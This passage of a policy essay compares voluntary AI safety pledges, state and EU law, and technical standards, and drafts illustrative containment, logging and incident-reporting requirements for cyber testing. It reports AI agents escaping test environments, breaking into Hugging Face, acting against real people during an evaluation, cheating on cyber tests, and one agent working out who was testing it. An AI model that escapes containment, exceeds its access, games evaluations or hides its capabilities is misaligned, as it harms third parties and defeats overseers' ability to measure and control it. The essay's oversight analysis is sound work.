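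The order of the dates is also odd, because companies are to hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the controls. Until those standards exist, the auditors may have little to examine. An early start could still help if the auditors comment on the drafts, but they would then be judging controls they had helped design.

In the Accord, "minimum internal standards" could mean one minimum shared by the six companies or a separate one for each. A shared minimum would be close to a standard for the American industry, while customers would have no easy way to compare six separate ones. The phrase may mean a shared minimum, because the Accord also commits the companies to meet and "establish standards and best practices".

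In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that the administration announced no mechanism for enforcing the agreement, and that the phrase "morally binding" was Trump's. Semafor described the December deadlines as binding, but LaCasse notes that the repercussions for missing them, if any, are unknown. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement a start, and its text acknowledges that the steps it sets out may later belong in law.

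Wang and colleagues offer a useful test of whether the Accord avoids the mistakes of 2023. They recommend that a commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show completion, suit the kind of company making it, and be verifiable by the public. They suggest, for example, that companies publish a report after six months on what they did about each promise. For the Accord, that would mean a report by the end of March 2027, but none of its four clauses requires one.

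Voluntary schemes can leave companies not even knowing what the target is. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary system under which the government would examine frontier models before release. Officials met the large developers in August about frontier rules, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the rules and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. Without access to the rules, a small company cannot use them to learn careful practice.

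### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III launched ten AI principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026. He had invited technology leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, then held confidential discussions to draft the principles. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that their aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to state human values and limits against which people can judge their choices.

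The Greek news site Newsit reports in *Βασιλιάς Κάρολος* that the companies signed no formal document and have no legal obligation to follow the principles. They took part in the discussions and sent representatives to the palace. Their commitment is looser than early reports implied, including LaCasse's, which called them signatories.

The principles are broader than the Accord. Under them, AI should serve people and the environment, society should share its benefits and burdens fairly, and AI should widen access to decent work and education. Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI* reports that the principles also call for rigorous testing before deployment. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) lists three areas in which absolute limits will need international agreement: biological weapons,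 AI that copies itself without human help, and attacks on critical systems.

None of this gives a company a target that outsiders could check. A developer that runs three tests and one that runs three hundred can both call their testing rigorous. The National quotes a principle that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". If a hospital's AI system gives a patient dangerous advice, the principle suggests that the hospital and the developer should both answer for it, but gives no way to divide the blame.

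The principle closest to a rule concerns human responsibility for grave decisions, such as killing, criminal convictions and access to healthcare. An inspector could ask a hospital whether a person made each decision to refuse treatment, but she would still need to know what counts as making a decision. A doctor who approves two hundred AI recommendations an hour has signed every refusal but considered very few of them. A standard could settle this by setting a minimum time for each case, or by requiring the doctor to record her own opinion before she sees the AI's recommendation.

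The principles state aims on which companies with different interests could agree and leave the methods for others to work out, so it would be unfair to criticise them for not providing methods. Sir John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them and said that engineers now had to turn them into responsible practice. He mentioned accountability at each stage of a system's life, continued testing and monitoring, and the ability to step in when something goes wrong, each of which could become a section of a standard.

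### What a law does that a pledge cannot

Wang and colleagues describe several ways for a company to avoid following a voluntary measure: it can stay out, claim to take part but do nothing, carry out only some of the recommendations, or carry them out in a way nobody can verify. A law prevents the first because it applies even to companies that would never sign a pledge. If it is backed by inspectors and penalties, it can also deter the others.

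Some developers want legislation. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in the same week that a bipartisan draft of a Great American AI Act appeared (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A company that intends to be careful has reason to want its competitors under the same obligation, but also to want one that suits its own methods. Tam describes several bipartisan proposals for independent audits, incident reports, tests before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but Congress has enacted none of them.

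States have legislated first, and California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A large developer must report critical safety incidents to the state, and its safety framework must describe how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, how it assesses and reduces the risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, with $500 million in revenue.

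New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 contained a general ban on unreasonably risky releases. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act now requires developers to publish frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Both laws would improve on the situation in which Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A developer must now follow its published policy while that policy is in force. It can still change the policy, though in California it must explain any material change. Neither law specifies a test that a model must pass, so developers decide most of what their frameworks require.

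For example, suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, publish safety frameworks. Alder promises not to release any model that completes more than 10 of 200 named intrusion exercises. Birch promises that senior staff will weigh the results of appropriate tests. Each company then releases a model that completes 30 of the exercises. Alder has broken its own policy, and the state can fine it. Birch's senior staff weighed the results, so Birch has kept its promise, although its model is just as dangerous.

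A law that enforces company policies can therefore punish the company that wrote the clearer policy. Alder's lawyers would advise it to write more like Birch next time. The state could argue that Birch's text has too little detail to count as a framework, but it would need an agreed definition of a framework. A standard could provide one by requiring every developer to name its tests in advance and state which results would stop a release. Alder's precision would then no longer put it at a disadvantage, because Birch would have to meet the same requirements.

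Older and more general laws have the opposite problem. They can impose serious consequences without telling companies in advance how to avoid them. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over a July 2026 break-in by its AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs rely on a California law against computer fraud. A court may eventually decide how responsible a developer is for what its agents do, but other companies will have had to choose their precautions long before then. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it could face unpredictable legal claims, and cited uncertainty about which laws apply to harm from chatbots.

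### One promise in three documents

As it stands, the Accord's promise that models will not enter technical systems "in unintended ways" commits a company to an outcome. If an agent breaks into another company's network, the developer has plainly failed, but until then nobody can tell whether the developer has been careful or just lucky.

A standard could describe the work that makes the outcome likely. Before a training run, staff would list the outside addresses the agents may contact. Software would log every attempt to reach any other address, alert a named person within ten minutes, and stop the run if she didn't respond. Once a month, a separate team would plant a violation without warning and record whether the alarm went off. An auditor could read the logs, count the missed alarms, and say whether the company met the standard. These figures are illustrations, and a committee would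 need evidence before choosing real ones.

If the Accord's signatories adopted that text, it would be much easier to tell when a company had broken its pledge, and outsiders can only trust a pledge if they can tell that. SB 53 also requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so if a company wrote the standard into its framework, the state would have specific requirements to enforce.

The standard would still have gaps that only a law can fill. A seventh company that never signed the Accord could ignore the standard. The auditor could see the logs only if the company agreed to show them, while a law can give an inspector the right to demand them. An employee who noticed that someone had switched off the alarm might fear for her job unless a law protected her, as California's law and Connecticut's narrower one do. And only a public authority could order the company to stop a run, since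 a standards body can at most withdraw its approval.

### Should the law contain the details?

Some critics of voluntary measures want much stronger laws. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the only way to reduce harm from AI is through legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who leads an association for safe and ethical AI, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but said companies can't keep deciding alone what happens, according to Infobae. Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, has asked Congress for safety disclosures and a separate AI regulator.

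One could go further and argue that legislators should write the detailed requirements themselves. Voters can remove legislators but not the members of a standards committee, where AI companies may hold many of the seats. Anyone can read a statute for free, whereas many formal standards cost money. And if the duty and the details arrive in the same document, companies are never required to be safe before they have been told how. On this view, a separate standard is unnecessary and gives industry an extra chance to weaken the rules.

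The argument works well for requirements that stay current for a long time. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is detailed, easy to check and unlikely to become obsolete when a new model appears. The same is true of whistleblower protections, an inspector's right to see records, and penalties. Legislators have little reason to wait for a committee before putting these into law.

Writing tests into law works badly. If New York's legislators had put a list of intrusion exercises in their bill in June 2025, developers would have begun to follow it in January 2027. Models might have solved every exercise by then, and replacing the list would take another vote. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that advances in technology, together with a lack of consensus, had made the proposals of an earlier House task force obsolete. Johnson's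 party leader opposes federal legislation, so he had a political reason to say this, but any law that specifies technical methods does risk becoming outdated.

Supporters of detailed law can fairly reply that legislators can tell a regulator to write the tests and revise them without a new vote. The regulator's rules would bind everyone and carry penalties, and companies would not control the drafting. This may well be better than a voluntary standard combined with a vague statute. But the regulator would be writing a standard in Brundage's broad sense. It would also need people who know which tests reveal a dangerous model, and most of those people currently work for the companies it would regulate.

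## Do experts know enough to write the standard?

Experts know enough to write parts of a safety standard for frontier AI. They can specify how to contain a model during a test, what to record and who should see the results, but not yet which score makes a model too dangerous to release. The documents that guide developers today likewise set out fairly exact procedures but vague limits.

Most of these documents bear on testing for dangerous cyber capability, which makes it a convenient topic for comparing them. Suppose an auditor visits Alder, the invented company from the earlier examples, shortly before it releases a model. She searches each document for requirements she can mark as met or not met.

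### What the existing documents require

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a process standard, in December 2023. It requires organisations that build or use AI to have a management system, a set of policies, roles and routines that managers maintain and improve. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess its risks, decide how to treat them, and consider how its systems could affect people and society. It must also audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out.

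One of these controls, on testing, requires Alder to document how it will check that its systems work properly, with criteria for using those checks. The auditor can confirm that the documents exist and that managers reviewed the results. But the standard doesn't prescribe intrusion exercises or other tests of dangerous capability, so Alder could meet it with weak cyber tests. Alder also decides which activities the management system covers. If it includes its commercial products but leaves out its research models, its certificate is genuine but doesn't apply to the research.

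The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023, is voluntary guidance with four parts: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", organisations choose ways to measure their risks, starting with the most significant, and document any risk that they will not or cannot measure. People who didn't build the system should help assess it. A 2024 companion document on generative AI lists easier cyberattacks as a risk. NIST meant organisations to adapt the framework to their own needs, so Alder can't formally fail it. The auditor could still check whether Alder has a list of the risks it can't measure.

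The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, comes closest to a standard for frontier developers. Signing it is voluntary, but it supports binding duties in the AI Act. Its ten commitments apply to the most capable models, and signatories must assess each model for four risks, including cyber offence. Their tests must be at least "state of the art" and try to draw out the model's full capability, as a real attacker would. Independent evaluators must also take part, unless the model is similar in safety to an existing one or the signatory can't find anyone qualified. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk, decide which are acceptable, and report to the EU's AI Office.

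The auditor can establish whether Alder did each of these things, but she will have trouble with "state of the art". The phrase keeps the Code up to date, because the required tests improve as the field does. But she and Alder can disagree about what the field's best tests were the month Alder ran its own.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, could help her to find out. It covers the procedures that developers use to test whether a model could help with advanced cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Forum calls the report a snapshot of current practice across the field. It sets no requirements, but an auditor can use it to see whether Alder's methods are unusual.

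In October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute argued that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that dangers now emerge earlier, during development. It set out the technical practices and controls it considered most urgent. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, says these address gaps in the cycle of training and testing.

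The AI Security Institute had found such a gap in its own work. It had given AI agents internet access during a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents used that access against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. Before resuming them, it tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring of tests as they run, and reviewed how it designs the tests and their environments.

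On 16 October, three American agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published similar advice, listing ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies want developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the systems around them. They advise developers to let agents reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway, and to be able to stop an agent quickly. They also define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. A "near-miss" is a case in which such an incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not happen.

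| Document | What the auditor can answer with yes or no | What she would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Has Alder documented its tests and the criteria for using them? Have managers reviewed the results? | Whether Alder gave enough weight to cyber misuse |
| NIST framework | Has Alder recorded the risks it can't measure? | Whether its measurements suit its biggest risks |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Did Alder test for cyber offence, define measurable tiers and report to the AI Office? | Whether the tests were state of the art and the tiers strict enough |
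| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Nothing, since it sets no requirements | How far Alder's methods match current practice |
| UK institute's changes to its own testing | Does someone monitor each test as it runs? | Whether the monitor would notice a subtle problem |
| US incident practices | Can agents reach any address outside the approved list? | Whether staff could stop an agent fast enough |

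The auditor's firmest answers are about containment, because she can try to reach an unapproved address from inside the test network and see whether the connection goes through. But no document in the table sets a score above which Alder must hold back its model.

### Who decides what counts as good practice

A formal standard gets much of its authority from the committee that approves it. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI has 45 participating countries, each with one vote, and 25 observers, according to *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* by Roberts and Ziosi. For the paper, the two Oxford researchers interviewed 50 people who write standards, use them or work on competing documents. One interviewee said they had never been involved in a more diverse standards process.

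Influence is less evenly spread. Countries in the Global South send small delegations and often abstain, while civil society groups and small companies struggle to find the time and money. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the work. Some big technology companies employ people to work on standards full time, but OpenAI and several other AI developers had largely stayed away. Roberts and Ziosi give the plausible reason that an AI model works well without a shared safety standard, which recalls Cihon's point about telephones. A committee may therefore represent dozens of countries but have few members who have ever tested a frontier model.

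Committees write standards by consensus, which requires members to put their objections in technical terms. This works well for questions such as the width of a rail, but badly for disputes about values. An ISO/IEC report on bias, for example, treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and doesn't deal directly with fairness. Consensus also takes time, because members who join late can reopen questions their colleagues had nearly settled.

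Scientific panels can move faster than standards committees because they don't have to agree on an instruction. They can describe a disagreement, while a standards committee has to resolve it, word the standard to avoid it or leave the subject out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) endorses no particular policy, and its advisers, nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, gave technical feedback only. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) had a steering committee that included Chinese, Canadian and American academics and a member of the Frontier Model Forum, all serving in a personal capacity.

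### From one laboratory to the rest

Most AI safety practices spread before any committee considers them. Ahead of its November 2023 summit, Britain encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, partly so that they could learn from one another, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR notes that every policy it studied in August 2024 used capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could assist a cyberattack.

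Ideas about containment spread much faster in 2026, after several AI agents escaped their test environments. On 29 September OpenAI proposed practices for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers attack their own test environments to find gaps, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and set monitors to pause a run before it causes harm. The company invited comments and said it was working on a framework to codify the practices.

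The American agencies published their ten practices 17 days later. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the agencies drew on established methods for handling cybersecurity incidents and on feedback from a NIST consortium group that works on monitoring and containing AI agents. The agencies and OpenAI had the same accidents to learn from, and security engineers have monitored and isolated untrusted software for decades, so the overlap between the two lists doesn't show that the agencies copied OpenAI's.

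Experts still disagree about how tight the containment should be. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that around 400 scientists called on 13 October for frontier models to start out "air-gapped", or physically cut off from outside networks. The agencies' approved list allows some outside connections. By November OpenAI allowed no live internet access in its frontier training, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A closed network is safer, but it can make a test less realistic, which is why the British institute had given its agents internet access. A committee would have to decide how much realism to give up for safety.

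### When experts disagree

A deeper disagreement concerns safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear engineers formally adopted the method in 1965, and AI researchers have recently borrowed it. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

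Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the AI researchers have left out most of the safety case method. Engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and revise it until the system goes out of use. In the AI version, developers mostly test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development. Tests are only one part of the argument that an engine is safe.

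Their cybersecurity example is a template for supporting the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. The template goes straight from the claim to the evidence, with no argument to connect them. For instance, Alder might report that its model failed all 200 intrusion exercises. That result is reassuring only if Alder can also explain why the exercises resemble real attacks and why a more skilled user with better tools couldn't get further.

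Feakins and colleagues also reject a proposal to turn safety cases into fixed standards, because each case should fit one system and change with it. That is a good reason not to standardise the argument in a safety case. A standard could still require developers to have a safety case, to begin it before training and to update it after any serious incident. An auditor could check all three, but would need expert help to judge whether the argument was good.

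*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reviews disputes of this kind at each stage of managing a risk, from planning to mitigation. It distinguishes a lack of scientific consensus from a conflict between new AI practices and established risk management. More experiments could help researchers agree on how well a test predicts real attacks, but they would do little to settle the argument over safety cases, because the two professions disagree about what a safety case is for.

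Experts can sometimes agree on a control while disagreeing about the danger. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, didn't sign the October letter and has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to humanity's existence. Someone who believes that still has reason to want better-engineered containment. A committee could therefore write a containment requirement without settling whether AI threatens humanity's existence.

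### What can be standardised, when and by whom

Roberts and Ziosi offer the most developed answer to whether standards bodies should write rules for frontier AI. Their test case is fairness in large language models. Researchers have long studied bias in systems that do one job, such as ranking job applicants, and have methods to reduce it. Much of that work doesn't apply to language models, because they produce text, change often and have thousands of uses. Countries also define discrimination differently. One interviewee said that a common American test for fairness in hiring would be illegal to use in Britain.

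They conclude that formal bodies should standardise "trailing-edge" problems, which experts understand well, and leave "leading-edge" ones to faster organisations. ISO and its partners would write general requirements for processes and management. Industry groups and government institutes would write the technical specifications, such as particular tests, and revise them often. A shipping container standard doesn't need this second layer, because manufacturers can work from the dimensions and performance requirements alone. But for an advanced AI model, a standard that requires testing is of limited use until someone specifies the tests.

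Roberts and Ziosi also consider replacing the traditional bodies. This happened with the internet, where newer groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force succeeded after ISO had largely failed. But internet companies needed common methods to connect their networks, and AI developers face no similar pressure over safety. The older bodies could supply some of it, because governments already know how to use ISO standards in law and certifiers know how to check compliance with them.

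Another option is for ISO to work faster. It has accelerated procedures, including one that lets an outside organisation submit its own specification for approval, and it can publish technical specifications before there is full consensus. Roberts and Ziosi think these routes are still slow compared with the pace of AI development, and that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to shape the result. They prefer the division of labour, though they found that some of the links it relies on are stronger than others. MLCommons, an industry consortium that writes benchmarks, has a formal link to the ISO and IEC committees, but links between standards bodies and government AI institutes appeared weak.

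ISO funded the research, and the proposal gives ISO a continuing role. But the proposal also advises ISO to avoid the newest and most prominent issues, which someone promoting ISO would be unlikely to recommend. A bigger limitation is the choice of fairness as the case study, and Roberts and Ziosi acknowledge that one case can't represent the whole field. Cyber testing involves fewer disputes about values, since most people already agree that breaking into a hospital's network is harmful. Roberts and Ziosi's argument about speed and technical difficulty, however, applies fully to cyber testing.

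### How long a standard takes

ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi. Some binding rules take much longer. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports that American workplace safety rules can take 10 to 12 years.

Frontier developers work on a much shorter schedule. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day that OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A committee that began a project on 1 September would finish in March 2028 if the work took 18 months, or in September 2029 if it took 36.

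Growth in capability matters more than the number of releases, which exaggerates the problem somewhat because a new model isn't always much more capable than the last. The AI Security Institute finds that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. If it doubled every four months, a model that could complete a one-hour task when drafting began could complete a task of about 23 hours after 18 months. After 36 months it could complete one of 512 hours, or roughly three months of full-time work for a person. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but a committee can't safely assume it will stop.

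British and American government testers published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024. A standard started that month and finished in 18 months would have appeared in June 2026. By then, two models had already completed one of the British testers' multi-step simulated attacks from start to finish. Tests that a committee had set at o1's level would probably have been too easy by the day they were published.

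### The case for waiting

Speed would matter less if experts agreed on how to measure dangerous capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* says that the science of measuring AI safety is still relatively immature and that there is little scientific consensus. The Forum's members run many of these tests, so they are well placed to judge, although companies that face regulation may also have an interest in emphasising uncertainty.

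Scores depend heavily on how a tester sets up the test. Testers usually cap the computing power an agent can use on a task, and the AI Security Institute found that raising the cap changes both the measured capability and how fast the field appears to be advancing. Suppose Alder's model solves 30% of a set of exercises under a low cap, and 55% with ten times as much computing power. If a standard set the limit at 40%, the model would pass under the low cap and fail under the higher one, though a well-funded attacker wouldn't be bound by either.

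Tests also become too easy, as the 200 intrusion exercises eventually would. An outdated test can still show that a model has passed a certain level, so it may be useful as a warning sign long after it stops helping to compare models.

Models can undermine a test, too. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score overstates an agent's skill if the agent finds the answer to an exercise without carrying out the intrusion, and understates it if the agent recognises the test and hides what it can do. In an experiment from April, the institute placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. The experiment did not test whether the agent would then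 behave differently, but a model that can work out who is testing it has an opportunity to adjust its answers.

Finally, an early standard can make a poor method permanent. Narayanan and colleagues warn that a standard tied to one design of AI system may not be useful for long. But by then companies will have bought tools and trained staff to meet it, and they will resist a change that makes those tools and training worthless. Safety cases may already be an example. Feakins and colleagues criticise the work of some AI researchers, and point out that influential international reports took their definitions of the method from those researchers.

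### The case for starting now

These objections count strongly against a standard made up of test scores, but much less against requirements to isolate a test, keep its records or report what went wrong. An auditor can check whether a network is closed, for example, without having a theory of machine intelligence.

Security practice is also older than frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* treats many conventional measures, from written policies to physical protection, as just as fundamental for AI as for ordinary software, though developers also have to add measures designed for AI. Some of these additions are still uncertain, but conventional measures such as locking server rooms are well established.

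Waiting is also risky, because accidents can happen before experts agree. The institute's agents acted against real people during a test meant to measure danger. The 400 scientists want organisations to adopt strict containment standards immediately, while governments work on formal oversight. Meanwhile, each company decides for itself what is adequate. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. It says its new requirements slow releases but let it proceed with more confidence. That is the company's own account, but it suggests a frontier developer can run such a process while continuing to build models.

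Standards can also be improved after the first draft. Narayanan and colleagues draw a lesson from cybersecurity, that standards should change in small steps as threats change. They also recommend testbeds to check whether AI standards work. The results would give a committee a better reason to revise a standard than its age. NIST has been experimenting with "zero drafts", early texts on which a wide range of people can comment before a formal committee takes over.

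A process standard written too soon can still do harm. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision. If a standard requires a review before each release and the reviewers never delay one, the company has spent money and outsiders feel safer than they should. A standard can address this by including some requirements that a careless company would visibly fail, such as a test of whether its alarms work.

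On balance, the arguments favor starting now on containment, record-keeping and incident reporting, and waiting on numerical limits on capability. A first standard can therefore leave those limits out.

### What a committee could write today

For cyber testing, a first edition might require the following. The figures are illustrations, and a committee would have to test them.

1. The developer runs each test in a network that agents can't leave. If a test needs an outside connection, a named manager approves each address in writing.
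2. The report on a test states the computing power allowed, the number of attempts, the tools supplied and whether the model's safeguards were on.
3. The developer repeats the tests that the model failed with ten times the computing power, and reports both results.
4. People who didn't build the model read at least 100 randomly chosen records of what the agent did, look for cheating, and publish how much they found.
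5. Before testing begins, the developer writes down which results would delay the release and who will decide.
6. The developer reports every control incident and near-miss to a public authority within a fixed number of days.

Alder's auditor could answer yes or no to nearly all of this. She might struggle with the near-misses, since people can disagree about what was "reasonably foreseeable". The fourth requirement would reveal much of the cheating that leaves a trace in the records, but it wouldn't catch a model that quietly performs below its ability. The institute has compared ten methods of detecting such behaviour. A committee could require developers to try at least one and report the result, without treating a negative result as proof that the model performed at its full ability.

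The fifth requirement is the weakest, because Alder could set its limit so high that no model would ever reach it. A committee could reduce this problem without defining an absolute level of danger. For example, it could require an outside team to examine a new model before release if the model solved 20% more of a shared set of exercises than any model already on the market. Because this rule compares models under the same conditions, the committee would need to know less about what a given score means in the real world. However, the rule would miss a model that was only slightly more capable than a competitor's dangerous one.

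The shared exercises would need replacing often, so they belong in a separate specification of the kind Roberts and Ziosi recommend. ISO or a national body could maintain the six requirements, while a government institute and the Frontier Model Forum revised the exercises every few months. Companies would need notice of each revision and a way to object, because new exercises could change their obligations without a vote by the main committee.

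A numerical limit on capability will take longer to set. The cadmium limit for rice is based on evidence about health, and a committee on cyber capability would need evidence that connects scores in a test network with successful attacks outside it. The committee would have to account for how well the targets defend themselves, and update the evidence as defenders start to use the same models. Without this evidence, it couldn't explain why a model just below its chosen limit was safe enough to release.

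## What makes companies comply?

Alder could ignore those six requirements even if a committee published them. Companies usually follow a standard because someone makes compliance a condition of something they need, such as a contract or access to a market, or because breaking the standard makes a fine or a lawsuit more likely. European law puts the most pressure of this kind on AI companies, though its formal standards so far suit makers of hiring software better than frontier developers.

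### A route into the European market

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, and separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. A high-risk provider must manage risk and keep logs, for example, but the Act leaves the methods open. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, are meant to supply those methods. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, any company that meets it gains a presumption of conformity with the legal duties that the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to authorities, who must show that the company falls short.

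Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Without a harmonised standard, it has to persuade an inspector that its logs are good enough, and it can't know in advance what will persuade her. With a standard, the company can follow the text, and an inspector who objects has to explain why that wasn't enough. This presumption of conformity makes wrongful penalties less likely, and such penalties weakened the incentive to be careful in the earlier game between Alder and Birch.

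A standard cited in the Official Journal begins with a Commission request that lists the legal requirements to cover. For the AI Act, the Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, accepted the request and gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in 2021. Experts join it through their national standards institutes. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers but don't draft. The committee uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and adds an annex that matches each clause to the law. National members then comment in a public enquiry and normally hold a formal vote. Finally, the Commission reviews the published standard and decides whether to cite it.

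The standards are late; the Commission originally wanted them by April 2025. That October, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have them ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft went well, members would skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with their comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought the changes could undermine consensus. A standard's legal force rests partly on that consensus, so saving time this way takes away some of the authority that makes the standard worth citing.

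CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation of it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a set of requirements for a quality management system, which makes it a process standard. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) shows that the standard on logging was still a draft in July.

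The European Commission decided that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management system that the EU AI Act requires, and asked for a new standard. A company that already holds a certificate for this international standard therefore still has to prove its compliance in Europe from the beginning.

Lawmakers also postponed the high-risk duties, whose deadline had made the standards urgent. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. A company that adopts EN 18286 today is presumed to comply with duties that don't yet apply to it. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but until the duties start, a careful provider gets little legal advantage over a careless one.

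The bigger problem for frontier developers is that none of these standards is about frontier models. The ones under way deal with high-risk systems. Article 40 of the Act also allows the Commission to request standards for general-purpose models, and meeting those would bring the same presumption. If standards bodies refuse a request or miss its deadline, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications", including for general-purpose models. Committees therefore have a reason to hurry, since they could lose control of the text.

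### What signing the Code gains

Until a harmonised standard for frontier models exists, developers that follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice may rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Those that don't must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Following the Code does not give a presumption of conformity, which the Commission's FAQ calls "unique to harmonised standards", so signatories still bear the burden of proof.

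Signing the Code also has some practical advantages. The Commission has told companies that don't sign to expect more requests for information, because it will know less about how they work. The Act also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Some companies judged these modest benefits too small. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, though both still have to comply with the Act.

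The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also order a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks its duties intentionally or negligently, withholds information or denies access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

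Withholding information is easier to prove than weak testing. Lawyers could argue for years over whether Alder's cyber tests were "state of the art", but not over whether it handed over its test records by the date in the Commission's letter.

### A fine against a month's delay

Even a maximum fine of 3% of turnover may not be enough to make a company delay a launch. Suppose Alder has an annual turnover of €20 billion, and full testing of its next model would delay the launch by a month, during which it would lose 5% of its revenue to competitors. A month's revenue is about €1.67 billion, so the delay would cost about €83 million.

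If Alder skips the tests, it risks a fine of up to €600 million. With a 10% chance that the Commission imposes the full amount, the expected cost is €60 million. On these figures, Alder saves about €23 million by skipping the tests.

The fine would deter Alder if the chance of paying it rose above about 14%. A precise standard could raise it that far by making a breach easier to prove. But 3% of turnover is only the maximum fine. If Alder expected to pay 1%, or €200 million, the chance would have to exceed 42%.

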